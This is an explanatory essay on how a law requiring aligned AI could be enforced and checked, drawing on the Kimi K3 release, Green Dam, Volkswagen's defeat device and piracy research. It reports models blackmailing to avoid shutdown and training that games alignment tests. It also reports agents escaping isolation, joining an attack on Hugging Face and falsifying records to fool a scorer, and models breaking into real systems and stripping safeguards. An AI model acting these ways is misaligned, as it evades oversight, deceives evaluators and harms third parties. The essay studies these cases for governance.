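# Requiring aligned AI: lessons from past attempts to control software

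## What a rule requiring aligned AI would have to control

Governments have tried many times to control software, by forbidding a program or by requiring everyone to use a particular kind. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) recounts that US officials considered prohibiting strong encryption and that a US court barred a developer from publishing a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. Many such attempts failed because software is easy to copy and publish. A law allowing only aligned AI models to be deployed would face the same problem. For the purposes of such a law, an aligned model is one that reliably acts as its developers and lawmakers intend, including in situations that nobody tested.

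A law requiring aligned AI would bind people and companies, so its drafters need to know who handles a model from development to use, and which of them could stop an unaligned one.

### Weights, training and safeguards

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two simple processing units, which are arranged in layers. During training, the developer runs huge numbers of examples through the model, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions, so an inspector cannot determine whether the model is aligned by reading its code. This is one of several reasons why alignment is hard to test.

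A working model consists of its weights and its architecture, which is the plan of how its units connect. Anyone who has both can run the model by loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators and passing a user's request through them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running a finished one costs a small fraction of that, though the largest models still need powerful hardware. Copying one costs about as much as copying any other large file.

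A finished model is also easy to change. Businesses use fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of new examples, to teach a model their own documents or house style. The same procedure can add or remove almost any other behaviour, including the behaviour that a law on alignment would be meant to control. Developers try to secure that behaviour with two kinds of safeguard. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of this training are stored in the weights, so they are included when the weights are copied. They also add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, but these work only if the person running the model keeps them switched on.

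### One model's route to its users

Kimi K3 is a useful example because in under two weeks it passed through nearly every kind of person or company that handles an AI model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced it on 16 July 2026. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put it within one generation of the best American models. At each step there was somebody a government might have pressured. A person, company or device is an enforcement point if a rule can reach it and the software has to pass through it, but many candidates meet only one of these conditions.

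Moonshot was the obvious first point of control. Until it released the weights, a government with power over the company could have made it test, change or withhold the model. Beijing has that power, and Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Legislatures elsewhere have to act indirectly, for instance by controlling chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced rules requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). These rules affect the training of the next model but not copies of the one already released.

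For its first eleven days K3 was a hosted model, meaning that it stayed on a company's servers and customers sent it requests over a network. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The operator of the server can turn customers away, as Moonshot did, watch what they ask for, replace the model for everybody at once, or shut it off.

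On 27 July Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website for downloading models). This made K3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) page had shown a countdown to the date. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size as 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights. No laptop has enough memory for that, so running K3 requires a server with many accelerators, and the owners of such servers are another possible enforcement point. They are a much weaker one for small models, which need less memory. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

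A rule could also reach the hub, which was the main source of K3 on release day but did not remain the only one. Willison found seven providers selling access that same day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever company runs the model a customer wants. Moonshot had anticipated this. Its licence requires any business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. The clause may well work on large hosting companies because they are easy to find, but licences have a poor record against anyone harder to find or sue. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

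A rule could also cover businesses that build products on the model. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it built one of its products on an open model from Moonshot, PBS reported. Such a company has an address, customers and a bank account, and a legislature could order it to build only on models that have passed a test. A programmer who uses a Moonshot model through Cursor depends on the product's maker and on whoever runs the servers, and a rule can bind both. But a laboratory that downloads K3 from the hub and runs it on its own machines depends on nobody after the download. A strict rule on hosts alone would probably cause both leakage, the share of use that escapes the rule in such ways, and displacement, the movement of users towards whatever the rule does not reach.

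### Why a mandate needs a restriction

A restriction forbids certain software, while a mandate requires software to have a certain property or component. A ban on distributing a particular decryption program is a restriction, and "only aligned models may be deployed" is a mandate. Officials can enforce the ban if they can recognise that one program, but to enforce the mandate they must be able to judge any model, including one that a stranger has just uploaded under an unfamiliar name.

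With hosted models this is at least manageable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, set this beside gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Had the same fault turned up there, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version, but it had no reliable way to stop anyone using and sharing the copies already out. (Hosting isn't watertight either. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have drawn out harmful behaviour by that route. The company can still close it.)

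A developer could release an open-weight model that passes whatever test the law sets. The next day, someone else could download the weights, fine-tune the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and upload the result under a new name. The altered model would have the same architecture, the same size and most of the same abilities, but it would do what the original refused to do. If the law binds only developers, and only at release, nobody would have broken it, even though an unaligned model is in use. To prevent that, the legislature must also forbid people to make, share, host or run the altered copy. The mandate would then include a restriction, and it would face the difficulties that governments have had with other restrictions.

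This case is realistic. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and they note that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off external filters. They also think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the job laborious.

A rule that forbids only malicious alteration would miss accidental changes. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change. A hospital that fine-tunes a certified model on its own notes might end up running an unaligned one without knowing it. The drafter therefore has to decide whether a certificate covers only the exact weights that were tested or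 also any models derived from them. The first option requires a new test for every fine-tuned version, and Hugging Face already held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. The second option certifies models that nobody has examined.

A rule could also require developers to monitor how their models are used after release and correct faults. This is reasonable for hosted models, but it effectively prohibits open-weight ones, because a developer cannot patch copies it does not hold. Nobel and colleagues argue that California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had this effect by imposing duties after release that no developer of a leading open-weight model could satisfy. They add that earlier restrictions on open-source software targeted narrow functions, such as encryption, and never came close to outlawing open publication itself. A legislature may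 decide that the most capable models should stay hosted, but it should do so openly, not as a side effect of a monitoring requirement.

### The dispute of July 2026

The release of K3 brought the United States close to making some of these choices in a hurry. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 American officials considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. They also considered a security advisory, supply-chain rules, and an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared for innovation blocked all of these measures. After K3 revived the effort, the options came to include sanctions and a ban on dealings between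 American cloud companies and the makers of the models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites *New York Times* reporting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs so that it gains similar abilities.

On 24 July, three days before the weights came out, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as those of the attackers. That July, for example, hosted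 models refused to process attack data when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The signatories also conceded that once weights are out, "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes nearly the same argument. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he holds that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. The two sides thus disagree mainly about how to respond to this problem. Commercial interests explain much of the disagreement, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic sells access to its own. They don't explain all of it, because OpenAI signed the letter and, according to the *Times*, had also pushed for restrictions on its Chinese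 rivals.

The administration backed off. Its August framework for advanced models was voluntary and said that nothing in it should restrict open models once released, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. As of mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) still found no Entity List action against the Chinese developers. According to Sharma, the restrictions Congress has enacted all work through the government's own purchasing, and Tom's Hardware doubted that anyone could enforce a wider ban on downloadable weights. Officials objected to K3 because of where it came from, how Moonshot had allegedly trained it and how it might help hackers, and hardly at all because of alignment. A law requiring aligned models would have to cover American models as well, and it would affect many of the same hubs, cloud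 providers and businesses.

Such a law has five means of enforcement to draw on, and each would have met K3 at a different place.

| Means | Who would have to comply | What it could have meant for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing publication | The developer, before release | Moonshot needs a permit before it uploads the weights |
| Control at the developer's servers | The developer, while it hosts the model | Moonshot corrects, limits or switches off the hosted version |
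| Distribution channels | Hubs, cloud companies, app stores, payment firms | Hugging Face removes the file, and hosting providers decline to run it |
| Hardware | Chip makers and data-centre operators | Sellers of accelerators vet their buyers, or data centres check what their customers run |
| Liability | Anyone who builds, alters, hosts or deploys a model | A company that deploys an unaligned copy pays for the harm it does |

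Licensing and server controls give a government the most power over a model while its developer still holds every copy. K3's developer stopped holding every copy on 27 July, so any rule about the copies made since then has to work through distribution channels, hardware or liability.

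## Writing a requirement that can be checked

However a legislature chooses to enforce a rule, some official will have to decide whether a particular model breaks it. Nobody can directly observe how a model will behave in untested situations, so the drafter has to write the rule about something an inspector can observe and hope that it tracks alignment closely enough. Lawyers call this a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50.

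A badly chosen proxy can make a law ineffective. The same article describes the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital tape decks to become common in homes, and its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the player copied from a hard drive and so fell outside the Act.

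A rule on aligned AI could require four kinds of proxy for alignment: a specific product, a feature, a test result, or a process such as risk assessment and audit. Each gives an inspector something different to check, but a firm could comply with any of them on paper and still deploy a model that misbehaves.

### Naming a product

A requirement to install a named product is the easiest kind to check, because an inspector only has to look for the product on the machine. In 2009 China tried to require a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort on every computer sold in the country after 1 July, according to the OpenNet Initiative, a research group that studied internet censorship. China said the filter was meant to protect children, but the group's bulletin, *China's Green Dam*, found that it could also block political and religious content.

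Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) analysed the program at the University of Michigan in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*. Green Dam compared web addresses with blacklists, looked for large areas of skin tone in pictures, and closed any application in which the user typed a banned phrase. The researchers found two serious security flaws in less than twelve hours. Green Dam copied each web address into a fixed amount of memory without properly checking that it would fit, so a website could use an overlong address to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the computer. A flaw in how the program loaded new blacklists could also let the maker, or anyone impersonating the maker, install other software. Several of the blacklists seemed to come from CyberSitter, an American filter, and the developers had left a 2004 CyberSitter news bulletin among the files. The developers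 patched the address flaw within days, but Wolchok and colleagues found another way into the patched version in just over an hour.

Flaws like these in an ordinary program endanger the people who chose it. The Chinese order would have put the flaws on every new computer in the country. A law that made every AI company run the same safety filter would carry a similar risk, because an attacker who learned to get past the filter at one company could get past it at all of them.

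According to HotHardware's *China's Mandated Site-Blocking SW is Pirated*, a manufacturer could also satisfy the order by supplying the filter on a CD without installing it. Users could avoid the filter too. Global Voices reported that Chinese volunteers who tested the program together found that it ran only on Windows and had no effect in Firefox.

On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the industry ministry postponed the order. Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* attributed the delay to bugs and widespread protests. In August the minister said that private buyers would not have to install the filter. The government kept the mandate only for schools and internet cafés, where it could find whoever ran the computers.

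### Requiring a feature

A rule can require a feature rather than a particular product. For an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using other software), the feature might be an off switch, a log of its actions, or a step at which a person approves each payment. The inspector tests whether the feature works. A firm can meet the wording of the rule with a feature that does nothing useful, such as an approval step that an employee clicks through two hundred times a day.

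A drafter could also regulate the model's training, for example by requiring developers to remove examples of deception or blackmail from the training data. An inspector could confirm that they had, but that would prove little about how the model behaves. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on models trained to imitate the answers of another model, the teacher. For some sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not stop the trained model from blackmailing in a contrived test, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The researchers still don't know exactly which features of the data pass on the behaviour.

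Inspecting only one stage of training has a further weakness, because the effect of that stage depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values, and an inspector who checked only the fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

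### Requiring a test result

A rule can limit what a product does in a test, regardless of how the product works. This approach seems well suited to AI, since nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. Governments have regulated car exhaust this way for decades. The best-documented case of software used to evade such a rule is in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits during testing but exceeded them on the road.

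In an official emissions test, technicians put the car on rollers, so that its wheels turn while it stands still, and drive it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test fairly, which also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognise it. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine software and its documentation:

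1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Nearly any ordinary start met the conditions, and the car then began in its clean mode, as if it were on the rollers.
2. The software measured how far the car had travelled and how long it had been since the car first passed a set speed.
3. It compared these figures with stored pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment in a known official test. Some versions held seven pairs and later ones ten.
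4. From 2009, three of the ten patterns also included a steering check, because a driver on rollers has no reason to steer. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled those patterns out.
5. Once the car had departed from every stored pattern, the software switched it to road mode and weakened the emission controls.

The software defaulted to clean mode and left it only when it had ruled out a test, so an error could not make a car fail. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had a practical reason to turn the controls down. With them fully on, the soot filter would have lasted about 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000, according to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite.

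Laboratory tests did not expose any of this. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), drove Volkswagen diesels on public roads with portable measuring equipment and found far higher emissions than the official tests had recorded. After they published their report in May 2014, regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year. The company admitted to the software only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next model year. The researchers had found the discrepancy without reading any code. Contag and colleagues later analyzed the code of 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406.

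Road testing also showed that the problem went beyond one company's fraud. British, German and French authorities then tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving, and about 90 percent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to the University of Michigan. Some of those manufacturers may not have cheated, because engineers can legally produce much the same gap by tuning an engine to a known test. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who analysed the Volkswagen code, told UC San Diego that dynamometer testing was no longer enough. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* later offered governments a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls through vehicle tests alone.

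### What a test can establish about alignment

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei called for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The alignment requirement is probably the hardest to write, because the tester wants to know what a model will do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

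In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show how a developer can pass such a test without solving the problem behind it. They tested models in fictional scenarios that offered a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing the engineer who was about to shut the model down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, acted unethically in 22 percent of runs. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model declined to do so reduced this to 15 percent. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Anthropic had also used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test,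 but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5.

Anthropic trained its model on the kind of case that the test contained, with no intent to deceive a regulator, and still produced a gap like Volkswagen's between behavior in the test and behavior outside it. Kutasov and colleagues call this method risky because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. They got better results by training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. About one twenty-eighth as much of this material produced the same improvement on the blackmail test, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the training looked nothing like the test. For a drafter, this means keeping the official scenarios secret, replacing them often, and requiring developers to disclose whether they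 trained on anything similar.

Even that may not be enough. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Testers may also lose some of their evidence. They have relied partly on the reasoning models write out before answering, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

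Where researchers have already described a fault and measured it well, however, a test result can be evidence of how a model behaves outside the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten familiar faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop them, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the legal definition of an aligned model also covers situations that nobody has tested, and Kutasov and colleagues say plainly that their own audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour there.

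Models may also try to manipulate the test itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had been running agents on a hacking benchmark, in which an agent breaks into a program and retrieves a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked. They could already forge the proof, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions to see how they had obtained it. So they looked for ways to falsify the record, and about 7 percent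 of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some small falsification.

This was a test of hacking ability, and it doesn't show that the same agents would fake an alignment test. But these agents studied the scorer without being told to, whereas Volkswagen needed engineers to write its detection software. A testing rule should therefore require laboratories to keep their records where the model cannot reach them, and to treat anything the model could have edited as weak evidence.

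An inspector could also use both of the methods that worked on cars. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to open an ordinary customer account with a hosted model and give it realistic work without announcing a test. The equivalent of reading the engine software is to examine the model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites work in which Lindsey's team altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to reduce its "evaluation awareness", or inclination to treat a scenario as a test. An inspector would need access to the weights to do this, and the law would have to grant that access for hosted models.

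### Requiring a process

A process duty requires a firm to assess the risks of a model before deployment, correct the problems it finds, keep records, report incidents and admit auditors. The inspector reads documents, questions staff and, if the law allows, examines the systems.

The best argument for this form is that nobody has to foresee the right test. An auditor can ask whether a developer trained on the official scenarios, which no test score would reveal, and can follow up a fault that appeared only last week. Auditors can learn much more when they have inside access. The METR investigators worked inside OpenAI for six days and read, largely with the help of AI agents, about 1,300 transcripts that included the unedited reasoning of the agents under investigation. No outside tester could have worked out the motive for the attack from those agents' scores.

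Critics object that process duties certify paperwork, and they have good evidence. American law already imposed such a duty on Volkswagen, but it relied on the company's honesty. To get a certificate, a manufacturer had to list every device that could alter the emission controls, and Volkswagen omitted the switch from its list, as Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* explains.

Honest paperwork can fail too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, during security tests, broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the internet. The company blamed its operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in its system cards, the documents that it publishes with each model. Anthropic had therefore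 done most of what a typical process duty would ask, and the incidents still happened. (In mitigation, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards.)

The auditor's dependence on the company is a further weakness. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also say that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls in the drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove much of that pressure, because the company could no longer refuse the next visit.

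The objection is decisive against a duty that a firm can meet by filing a document. It is much weaker if the law forbids deployment until the firm has corrected the faults it found and an auditor has retested the model on cases the auditor chose. A process duty written that way includes a test that the firm cannot prepare for by studying a published list.

### When an altered model counts as a new one

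All four forms need a definition of "the same model". The strictest definition uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. This is easy to check and leaves little to dispute. But it counts a model as new even after a harmless change, such as the common practice of compressing weights to fit on a smaller machine.

Another option is to measure how much further training someone has done. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Computing power may be a sensible proxy for new abilities, but it is a poor one for alignment. Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's behaviour drastically with 3 million tokens (word fragments) of text, which is tiny by the standards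 of model training, and someone who wants to remove safeguards can also do so cheaply.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that developers would have to join before deployment and review twice a year. To save work, developers could group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable members. A copy without safeguards is usually no more capable than the original, so a family entry could hide the removal of safeguards, which is the change that matters to a law on alignment. A more helpful proposal would require businesses to verify that any model they use is on the register, which would give a firm that deploys an altered copy a reason to ask where it came from.

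A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one of the fictional scenarios when the text gave the AI a name other than Claude. A certificate should therefore cover the weights and the standing instructions, filters and tools the firm deploys with them.

The most workable rule is probably to treat any change to the weights as creating a new model, make whoever deploys that model for others responsible for it, and vary the amount of retesting. A clinic that has fine-tuned a certified model on its own letters could run a short official set of tests, while a company serving millions of people would undergo the full examination. Someone who only experiments at home would have no obligations until they shared or deployed the result.

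### One duty in four forms

Suppose a legislature wants to ensure that AI agents doing office work never threaten people to reach a goal. The table applies four drafts of this requirement to two systems, an agent running on its developer's servers and a copy of an open-weight model that an insurance firm has fine-tuned on its own emails.

| Form | Draft of the duty | Hosted model | Fine-tuned copy | Copies that the form misses |
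|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named product | Every agent must run the ministry's threat filter | Inspector finds the filter on the servers | The firm can install the filter, which takes no account of the changed weights | Those whose operators switch the filter off, and those whose threats it fails to recognise |
| Feature | A person must approve every message that an agent sends outside the firm | Inspector sends trial messages and reads the log | The firm must build the approval step again, because it is not in the weights | Those that run without the step, or with a person who approves everything |
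| Test result | No agent may be deployed if it makes a threat in the official scenarios | Inspector tests the live service as a customer | The original's pass is no evidence, so the firm must test again | All later copies, if the duty applies only at release; otherwise those that nobody submits, and those trained on the scenarios |
| Process | The deployer must assess, correct and record the risk of threats after every change, and admit an auditor | Auditor examines training records and incidents | The firm can document its own changes but needs the original developer's records for the rest | Those of operators with no address or records, and those with good files and bad behaviour |

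An inspector can check any of these drafts against the hosted model, so the choice there depends on which proxy tracks the behaviour best.

A test or process duty that applies at deployment can bind the insurance firm, which has a known address and a licence it could lose, provided the law makes the firm responsible for its own changes. Someone who downloads the same weights, removes the safeguards and runs the result on a private server will not install the filter, build the approval step, submit to the test or admit an auditor. None of the four drafts controls that copy, and the damage to the rule depends on how many such copies exist and how capable they are.

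## Estimating how far an altered copy will spread

An altered model does little damage to a rule if it stays on one private server, but the same file could reach a million machines through a popular download site. To judge which is likelier, a drafter can draw on studies of pirated music and films, which, like AI models, cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy.

### The five things that copying needs

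The best-known analysis came from four Microsoft researchers in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the networks and habits through which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed around a school. (The word has since come to mean hidden websites.) They started from three assumptions:

1. When a file goes out to a mass market, some of the people who receive it will be able to copy it.
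2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people to one another.

Copy protection will therefore fail for any popular file. A scheme may stop nearly everybody, but a few experts will get past it and everyone else can then copy the experts' version, so the average user's skill hardly matters.

Biddle and colleagues modeled the darknet as a directed graph. Each user is a point, and an arrow, labeled with speed and delay, runs from one user to another if the second can copy files from the first. A file can spread from its first supplier to anyone who can be reached by following the arrows. Removing one point, such as a website, therefore cuts off only the users who can't be reached by another route, and it doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

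For the graph to work as a distribution system, its users need five things: a way to put in new files (injection), a network to carry them (transmission), devices that can use them, a way to find them (search) and somewhere to keep them (storage). Biddle and colleagues saw most campaigns against piracy as attempts to take away one of these. Lawyers mostly attacked search. For example, courts made Napster police its central index.

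| Need | A pirated song around 2002 | An altered AI model now |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Anyone with a CD drive | Someone with the skill and computing power to remove the safeguards, once for each model |
| Transmission | A telephone modem, about ten minutes a song | Broadband, from under a minute to several hours |
| Devices | Any home computer | A laptop for small models, a server full of accelerators for the largest |
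| Search | Napster's index, then other file-sharing programs | Model hubs and ordinary search engines |
| Storage | Users' hard drives | Hubs, mirror sites and private drives |

On Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central index, a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the files, because most users downloaded without offering anything in return. Those few suppliers were good targets for lawsuits. But Biddle and colleagues expected that if lawsuits closed the global networks, people would copy files within overlapping groups of friends and coworkers. Popular files would still spread, since only a few people in each group would need to have them.

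The analysis leaves out military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. A hosted model's weights are an industrial secret, so the darknet argument gives no particular reason to expect them to leak, though a rival can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The argument applies in full to weights that a developer publishes.

Some critics think the distinction won't last. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, compares guarding weights with guarding the source code of Unix, the operating system that universities ran in the 1980s. AT&T gave universities the code under severe legal restrictions, which Muffett says people largely ignored. The comparison works well for weights that a company hands to hundreds of outside laboratories, but less well for weights that never leave the company, because AT&T's restrictions failed among people who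 already had the code.

### How the odds of a leak grow

As a middle option between hosting a model and publishing it, a developer can give the weights to a limited list of outsiders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists "controlled download for approved users" as an option for a model that seems too risky to publish outright. Whether the model stays restricted depends heavily on how many outsiders receive the weights.

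Suppose n organisations hold the weights, and each has the same probability p of leaking them within a year, independently of the others. One organisation keeps the weights in with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5 percent, the probability of a leak within a year is about 53 percent with 150 holders and 99 percent with 1,000. To keep it under 10 percent, the developer could approve no more than 21 organisations. If those 21 hold the weights for five years at the same annual risk, the probability rises to about 41 percent.

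Real leaks may be correlated, for example because the holders all use the same storage software. If the average risk per holder stays at 0.5 percent, correlation lowers the probability of at least one leak. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the software is sound and nobody leaks, and a 50 percent chance that it is flawed and each holder leaks with probability 1 percent. With 1,000 holders, the probability of at least one leak is then 50 percent, compared with 99 percent if leaks were independent. But a shared flaw usually adds to each holder's existing risk. If there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would expose every copy, the probability of a leak will be at least 10 percent however few holders there are, and a regulator would do better to inspect the software than to reduce the number of holders.

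For an open-weight model, the same formula gives the probability that somebody who downloads it will remove the safeguards and publish the result. For example, gpt-oss-120b has three million downloads a month. If only one download in a million led to a published altered copy, the probability of at least one such copy within a month would be 95 percent. Many of those downloads are repeats by the same machines, which inflates the estimate, but the true rate is probably far higher than one in a million. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

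People can download an altered copy within hours of its release. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, fills 500 gigabytes, which takes about 67 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second and about 11 hours at a tenth of that speed. On the 56-kilobit modems that most people still had in 2002, it would have taken more than two years. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. A takedown procedure that gives the uploader a week to reply will therefore usually finish after the file has spread.

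### What copy protection achieved

Film studios scrambled DVDs with the Content Scrambling System so that only licensed players could play them. A program called DeCSS undid the scrambling. Biddle and colleagues describe the system as weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks, in which what someone learns by defeating one player works on all the others. The DeCSS code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law made developing such tools a crime.

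DVDs were nevertheless a huge commercial success. Biddle and colleagues observe that someone broke the scrambling very soon after home users had enough compression, storage and bandwidth to share films. Before that, a film's size probably protected it at least as well as the scrambling did. Size may now protect the largest AI models in a similar way, because few people own a machine that can run them, but this protection would also weaken as equipment improves.

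The best figures on the value of a temporary lock concern Denuvo, software that publishers build into PC games to prevent copying. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes research by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, who studied 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers cracked some games almost at once and others much later. According to the abstract quoted in TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%*, Volckmann treated the timing as largely random and used it to estimate what each game would have earned with its protection intact.

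Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue, while one after six weeks cost about 5 percent. Over the first twelve weeks, heise online's *Games* gives an average loss of 15 percent and a median of 20. After twelve weeks the loss was close to zero, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann as seeing "little justification" for keeping the copy protection longer than three months. These figures are estimates, because Volckmann inferred sales from user reviews and player counts. Still, they suggest that a publisher can profit from copy protection even when it expects hackers to break it.

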